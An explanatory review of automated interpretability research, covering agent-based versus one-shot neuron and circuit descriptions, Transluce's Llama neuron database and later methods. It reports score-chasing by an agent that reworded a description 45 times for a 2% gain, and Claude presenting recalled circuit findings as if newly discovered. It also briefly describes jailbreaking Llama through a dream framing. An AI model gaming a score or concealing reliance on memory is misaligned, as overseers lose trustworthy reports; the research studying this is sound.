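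The result calls for caution because the study covers only one late layer in each of two networks. The researchers also replaced GPT-4V with GPT-4o, a newer and cheaper model that they considered better. The workers were not experts, which may favor simple concepts. The researchers had devised both of the top methods themselves, and Linear Explanations, which fits the whole range of activations using SigLIP, was well suited to their measure. But deliberate favoritism seems unlikely, since Describe-and-Dissect came from the same laboratory and finished last. The 2026 version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations*, reaches the same conclusion about MAIA.

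The near-tie between MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect may be the most informative result. Describe-and-Dissect used Llama 3.1-8B, a much weaker language model than GPT-4o, and ran only one experiment, the fixed check at the end. If the freedom to design and repeat experiments helped much with this task, MAIA should have been well ahead.

### When an agent appears to match the experts

Tamar Rott Shaham, who led the MAIA project with Schwettmann, later worked on *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), a study of how such agents can look better than they are. The researchers built a new agent from Claude Opus 4.1 rather than testing MAIA, and Schwettmann was not an author. The agent's task was to explain circuits, which are groups of components in a language model that together perform a task. Most of the components were attention heads, which carry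 information from one position in a text to another.

The researchers took six circuits for which human experts had already published the role of each component. Their agent made about 14 tool calls per component, for instance to see which tokens an attention head attends to or to replace its output with the output from another prompt. In a one-shot version, Claude received a fixed set of results from the same tools. GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the published roles. The agent did about as well as the one-shot version, and both came fairly close to the experts.

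Haklay and colleagues argue that this comparison leaves out the agent's better research process, since the agent could test its ideas on new prompts and the one-shot version could not. The comparison could also show little of the benefit of a better process, because each circuit has only two to seven published roles and a vague description could still count as a correct match.

The published roles were not always right either. Experts had called one head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got most of the head's attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejected the label would have received a lower score.

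Claude's memory of published research was a more serious problem. One famous circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit without running any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles. During the analysis, Claude had not mentioned recognizing the task, and most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper, so a reader could easily have mistaken them for discoveries. For another circuit, Claude did not recall the published findings but guessed a broadly similar mechanism.

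To see how far Claude relied on memory, the researchers corrupted the experimental results:

result shown = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

Claude's accuracy hardly changed while α was below 0.7 but fell sharply above that. If Claude were only reciting from memory, its accuracy would have stayed high even at α = 1, so memory cannot explain all of it. Below 0.7, Claude may have been filling gaps from memory, or enough of the real signal may have remained for it to read.

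Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. For each pair of heads, they exchange the weights that determine where a head looks, then separately those that determine what it writes, and compute

distance = ½ (√J_look + √J_write)

where each J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, here the model's predictions before and after the exchange. A good grouping puts heads that are close by this distance together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groupings scored 0.02 to 0.21 across five tasks and random ones −0.28 to −0.18. The agent averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the one-shot version between −0.09 and 0.02. This avoids both memory and faulty labels, but it judges only which heads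 belong together. A correct group with a completely wrong description would get full marks.

### Other comparisons with one-shot methods

Later studies differ on how much agents help, partly because they measure different things. None of them tested MAIA. Most describe features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

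Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report large gains from having an agent revise its descriptions of features. The agent starts from a one-shot description, tests it on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 that should not, and revises it up to four times. They then rank all the versions on seven measures. A revised version came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But when there are four revisions and one original, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance if all five were equally good. The agent also used the same seven measures to guide its revisions, so these figures are little evidence of improvement.

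Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, make a fairer comparison, because their agent and the one-shot method both used GPT-5 and the same exemplars. Averaged over 12 layers in three language models, with ten features per layer, the share of newly written texts that activated the feature rose from about 0.30 to 0.59. The accuracy of predicted activations on existing texts rose much less, from about 0.64 to 0.71, because experiments are good at catching descriptions that are too broad but seem to help less with finding everything else a feature responds to. For one feature, the one-shot description was negative contractions with "n't", but the agent tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't". The audit of GPT-4's explanations found that such overly broad descriptions were common.

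A study posted on the forum LessWrong found no gain from using an agent. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared an agent with Delphi, EleutherAI's one-shot system, on 27 features. In their main measures, a model reads a description and judges which sentences or words activate the feature. The agent averaged 81.6%, Delphi 83.8% and human experts 67.6%. The researchers suspect that the scoring is at fault because it gives careful descriptions lower scores. The description "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% at picking out sentences, while a human description that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. However, the researchers set the criteria by which the human descriptions were better, so this evidence is only suggestive.

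The agent's behavior is harder to explain away. It could check its score as it worked, and for one feature it reworded its description 45 times to try for a 2% gain, without running another experiment. It seldom used its tool for testing how a feature affects the model's output, and using that tool could not raise the score. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) guards against this kind of score-chasing by testing an agent's final choice of feature on data the agent never sees.

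Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the problem of memory by testing their agent on 84 small artificial circuits whose workings they knew from the programs behind them. They left out the famous "Mary and John" circuit for this reason. When they removed the agent's hypothesis-testing stage, its accuracy at naming a circuit's task fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the language model. So experiments helped, at least on circuits much simpler than those in ordinary models.

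They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without telling it what steps to follow. It named the task correctly about 77% of the time, as often as their own agent did. But it intervened on the circuit to test its explanation in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it worked out the answer from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

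## Transluce's descriptions of Llama's neurons and the score that selects them

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 MLP neurons. Describing them all by running experiments with MAIA, which cost about $65 per 100 neurons, would cost roughly $300,000. In 2024, Transluce described them for about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron, with a one-shot method. Instead of running experiments, Choi and colleagues had an explainer model write 25 descriptions from each neuron's exemplars, then used a simulation score to choose one. The quality of the database therefore depends on how well that score identifies good descriptions.

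### How the pipeline works

A neuron in Llama can have a negative or positive activation, so Transluce gives each neuron two descriptions, one for each direction. The two are sometimes related. For example, one neuron has its most negative activations on text about the Pacific Northwest and its most positive on phrases such as "east coast".

The text comes from conversations with chatbots and from web pages. The team divided it into three equal parts, for writing descriptions, choosing between them and testing the winners. For each direction of each neuron, the pipeline then works as follows:

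1. The explainer, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, reads 10 to 20 exemplars in which brackets mark the most strongly activating tokens. It writes a description, and repeats this 25 times with varying exemplars.
2. For each description, the simulator predicts the activation on every token of 25 new excerpts. Twenty of these are the neuron's top excerpts in the second part of the text, and five are random.
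3. The description with the highest simulation score, calculated over all the tokens together, wins.

Generating several candidate descriptions matters because their scores vary widely. In one example with five candidates, a description about technical terms scored 0.04 and one about stability and reliability scored 0.08. The highest-scoring candidate, at 0.86, was a list of word fragments containing "ab", such as "stab" and "LAB".

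To train the explainer, the team had the ordinary GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons in both directions, then fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. The simulator is a copy of Llama itself, fine-tuned first on randomly chosen descriptions and then on the best ones, as ranked by its own earlier version. This keeps costs down, but the explainer learned to write descriptions that score well on the simulator, which itself learned from descriptions of that kind.

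In most layers, the most common scores were around 0.5 or higher, while OpenAI's had clustered near zero. The two sets of scores aren't comparable, though, because the model, the text, the simulator and the mix of excerpts all differed.

### The comparison with a human

Choi and colleagues also compared the descriptions with those a person wrote for 100 random neurons. They had four experts each describe a few neurons and picked the one who scored best, who was one of the paper's authors. This person saw the same exemplars as the explainer and could check a description's score and try again. The final scores came from the third part of the text.

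| Simulator | Transluce's descriptions | Human descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama, 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Prompted Llama, 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the predictions account for, so a score of 0.61 means about 37% and 0.55 means about 30%. With the prompted simulator, which had no special training, the shares are 14% and 12%. These figures come from a sample of mostly top excerpts, and the share could be lower on ordinary text.

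The author who wrote the human descriptions had a stake in the result, but was also the best of four people at getting high scores, so an outsider might well have done worse. A bigger problem is that the author wrote about three descriptions per neuron and the explainer wrote 25, which probably accounts for some of the gap in scores. The value of a higher score can also be unclear. For one neuron, both descriptions said that it responds to terms from reinforcement learning and gave a few examples, yet the explainer's scored 0.83 and the author's 0.74.

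The explainer still scored higher with the prompted simulator, so the fine-tuned simulator's familiarity with the explainer's style can't fully explain the result. By this score, the descriptions seem about as good as those a careful person would write in a few minutes.

### What the score can miss

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a fine-tuned simulator may learn links between wording and activations that mean nothing to a human reader. Descriptions could then score well because they improve the simulator's predictions, even if they don't help people. The fall from 0.61 to 0.38 is consistent with this, but it could equally mean that fine-tuning made the simulator better at predicting activations. The team suggests testing this by having people predict activations from the descriptions and training the simulator on their answers.

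They also acknowledge that the score is based mostly on top activations. The five random excerpts are meant to penalize descriptions that are too broad, but as the 2023 audit of GPT-4's explanations argued, five will rarely include text that resembles what activates the neuron but doesn't activate it.

Oikarinen and colleagues used sanity checks to measure how much this kind of sampling matters. They did not test Transluce's descriptions, but one of the scores they tested is close to Transluce's. A sound score should fall when they remove half of the correct labels, which mimics a description that is too narrow, and also when they add enough random wrong labels to double the total, which mimics one that is too broad.

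| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were extra |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over the full dataset | 99.4% of neurons | 99.9% |
| Correlation over top and random samples | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Recall alone | 98.7% | 0% |

They also tested the scores on neurons whose correct concept they knew, measuring how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, full correlation reached 0.88, recall alone 0.67, and the top-and-random version 0.66. The results were essentially the same when the wrong descriptions were real categories that were too broad, such as "animal" for "dog", instead of random labels.

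Their samples were half top excerpts and half random ones, while four-fifths of Transluce's are top excerpts, which should make the score even less sensitive to descriptions that are too broad. Scoring every token separately helps somewhat. For example, an excerpt about reinforcement learning contains many other technical words, so the description "technical terms" would lead to predicted activations that don't occur. But this only catches near misses that appear in the neuron's top excerpts.

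Transluce found the same weakness when it put the descriptions to use. Its Monitor interface lets people search for neurons by description and then strengthen or suppress them. After pilot experiments, the team concluded that it needed a score based on precision, because someone who edits a neuron needs to know about related contexts where the neuron is inactive. The team also saw cases where a behavior depended on activations below the top range, which the descriptions may not cover.

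### "Bible" neurons and multiple descriptions

Monitor also found neurons whose descriptions were about the Bible but which were active on unrelated text. Choi and colleagues suggest that superposition may be the cause, in which case the neurons are polysemantic. The descriptions may instead have been too narrow. The pipeline can't easily distinguish these explanations, because it keeps one description per direction and the top excerpts may all be biblical.

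One remedy is to give each neuron several descriptions. PRISM gave each GPT-2 XL neuron five, but only the best of the five showed a clear gain. *NeuronScope* applies the idea to Llama-3.1-8B. One model drafts broad explanations, another splits them into separate conditions, and a clustering step merges the duplicates. A third model rewrites each remaining description for up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round, and keeps the version that scores best.

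In the four Llama layers tested, neurons had 4.5 to 5.5 descriptions on average. Rewriting raised the mean simulation score by about 0.05 in each layer, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5. That is a small gain for up to 40 extra attempts to raise the same score. The study used the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, and these neurons may have more meanings than most.

*NeuronScope* compares its descriptions with those from Transluce's method only by printing them side by side. For one neuron, Transluce's method described American cities with a university or similar institution nearby, such as Corvallis and Rolla. *NeuronScope* gave three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions or events, and any town in the world. Each contains the one before, so they aren't three unrelated meanings. The last also looks too broad if the neuron prefers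 college towns. A neuron with five descriptions may therefore represent fewer than five concepts, and nobody has yet shown that this approach does better than Transluce's on the same test.

### Are neurons the right thing to describe?

Many researchers would describe the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of polysemantic neurons, hoping that each feature will have a single meaning. Choi and colleagues chose neurons because they already found the descriptions useful and didn't need to train a second network. Their pipeline would also work on features.

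Transluce made a stronger case in January 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons it takes to reproduce a behavior, compared with how many features. Schwettmann is one of the four authors. The main test was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". Let m be the strength of the model's preference for the correct verb. The researchers keep a set of neurons C, fix all the others at their average activations, and calculate

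faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with everything fixed at its average. A value of 1 means that the chosen neurons reproduce the preference on their own. About 200 neurons came close to this, which is roughly as few as with autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favored features partly because they used the MLP layer's output, where the neurons' activations are already mixed together. Sets chosen from that output had to be about 100 times larger.

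This is a good answer to the objection that networks spread each behavior over too many neurons to study, but not to the objection that a single neuron can have multiple meanings. A set of 200 neurons could reproduce verb agreement perfectly even if each one also had several other functions.

A second experiment used Transluce's descriptions directly. The researchers asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, strengthening or suppressing the group changed Llama's top answer in ways that fit the group's supposed role. For example, when the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, Llama named the capital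 of another state.

One neuron, described as the word "is" in the context of state capitals, had a large effect by itself. Changing its activation made Llama name the state instead of the capital on most of 50 similar questions. The 2023 audit had found no single neuron in GPT-2 XL that could change an answer as predicted, but it used a different test, swapping activations between prompts. So some of Transluce's descriptions do lead to neurons that affect Llama's answers. But the 23 neurons are 9% of those the method found, and people chose them for their clear descriptions, so the result is weak evidence about the typical description. Arora and colleagues list better descriptions among the things still needed.

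### From what a neuron detects to what it does

The description of the "is" neuron covers only when the neuron is active. The researchers had to change its activation to learn that it pushes Llama towards naming a capital. Choi and colleagues had listed this as a limitation of their method, which describes what a model represents but not how it reaches a decision.

The same four researchers took up this problem in April 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe groups of neurons by their causes and effects. For a neuron with activation m, they estimate

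- the influence of each earlier token: xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ
- the neuron's effect on each possible next token: m · ∂yⱼ/∂m

Here xᵢ is the model's representation of token i, and yⱼ is the model's score for next token j. Each derivative measures how much one quantity changes when the other changes slightly. The estimates also showed why exemplars can mislead. The eight preceding tokens largely accounted for a neuron's activation only in Llama's first three layers. In later layers, the cause was often further back in the text, where a reader looking at the highlighted word might miss it.

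ADAG groups neurons that have similar causes and effects, and AI models write and score descriptions of each group. On eight groups that people had selected for the Dallas question, ADAG's descriptions of causes scored 0.77, compared with 0.78 for a human expert's, and its descriptions of effects scored 0.81, compared with 0.65. The explainer had 20 attempts at each description, and a simulator again did the scoring, so this comparison has much the same weaknesses as the one from 2024.

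The better test is whether a description predicts what happens when someone changes the neurons. The researchers used a prompt in which a hurried person has five pills left over and can't remember which to take. Llama gave harmful advice 28% of the time. They then silenced or doubled the activations of five groups:

| ADAG's description of the group | Harmful advice when silenced | When doubled |
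|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first group behaves as its description suggests, and silencing it has a large effect for a group of only 13 neurons. The last two groups don't match their descriptions. Silencing "medication safety deflection" should have made Llama less safe, but it eliminated the harmful advice. Silencing "unsafe pill advice framing" should have reduced the harmful advice, but it doubled it. Each figure comes from 50 responses, but these differences are too large to be chance. ADAG improves on descriptions that leave out effects altogether, and it finds groups worth testing. But choosing which neurons to silence from the descriptions alone would sometimes have increased the harmful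 advice.

### Training an assistant to predict behavior

Transluce has also tried replacing the hand-built pipeline. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), Huang, Choi and colleagues, including Schwettmann, argue that agents such as MAIA are limited by their reliance on general-purpose models not trained for interpretability. They train an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder reduces Llama's activity on each token to 16 active concepts out of 32,768. The decoder receives only those concepts and learns to predict the text that follows, and later to answer questions about Llama. The training therefore rewards concepts that help predict behavior, whereas Transluce's earlier score rewarded only the prediction of activations.

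The decoder can reveal things that Llama does not report. In one test, the researchers got Llama to give dangerous instructions by presenting them as part of a dream. The decoder identified what Llama was about to do in 50% of cases, compared with less than 30% for asking Llama itself and for each of the other methods. But on another trick, and on a test of whether Llama had used a secret hint, the decoder did best without the 16-concept limit, and removing that limit also removes the short list of concepts that would let a person check its answer.

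Another weakness of the list is that its descriptions come from the 2024 pipeline and the same simulator scores them. When Llama refused harmful requests, the decoder's explanations often cited legal liability. Huang, Choi and colleagues found support for this in a concept that was among the most active in 48 of 50 refusals. The concept's description covers full stops, legal or formal contexts, circumstances of responsibility and references to future events. A description that broad could fit almost any refusal, so the match is weak evidence. The explanation for Llama's error of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 is better supported. Concepts related to dates were among the most active over 90% of the time, and Transluce had already shown that suppressing date neurons corrects the error.

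With enough training data, sparse autoencoder features overtook the new concepts on simulation score, and they were better at revealing ideas that the researchers had planted in Llama's activity. One of the team nevertheless argues in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that training assistants in this way is better than trying to understand networks completely from the bottom up.
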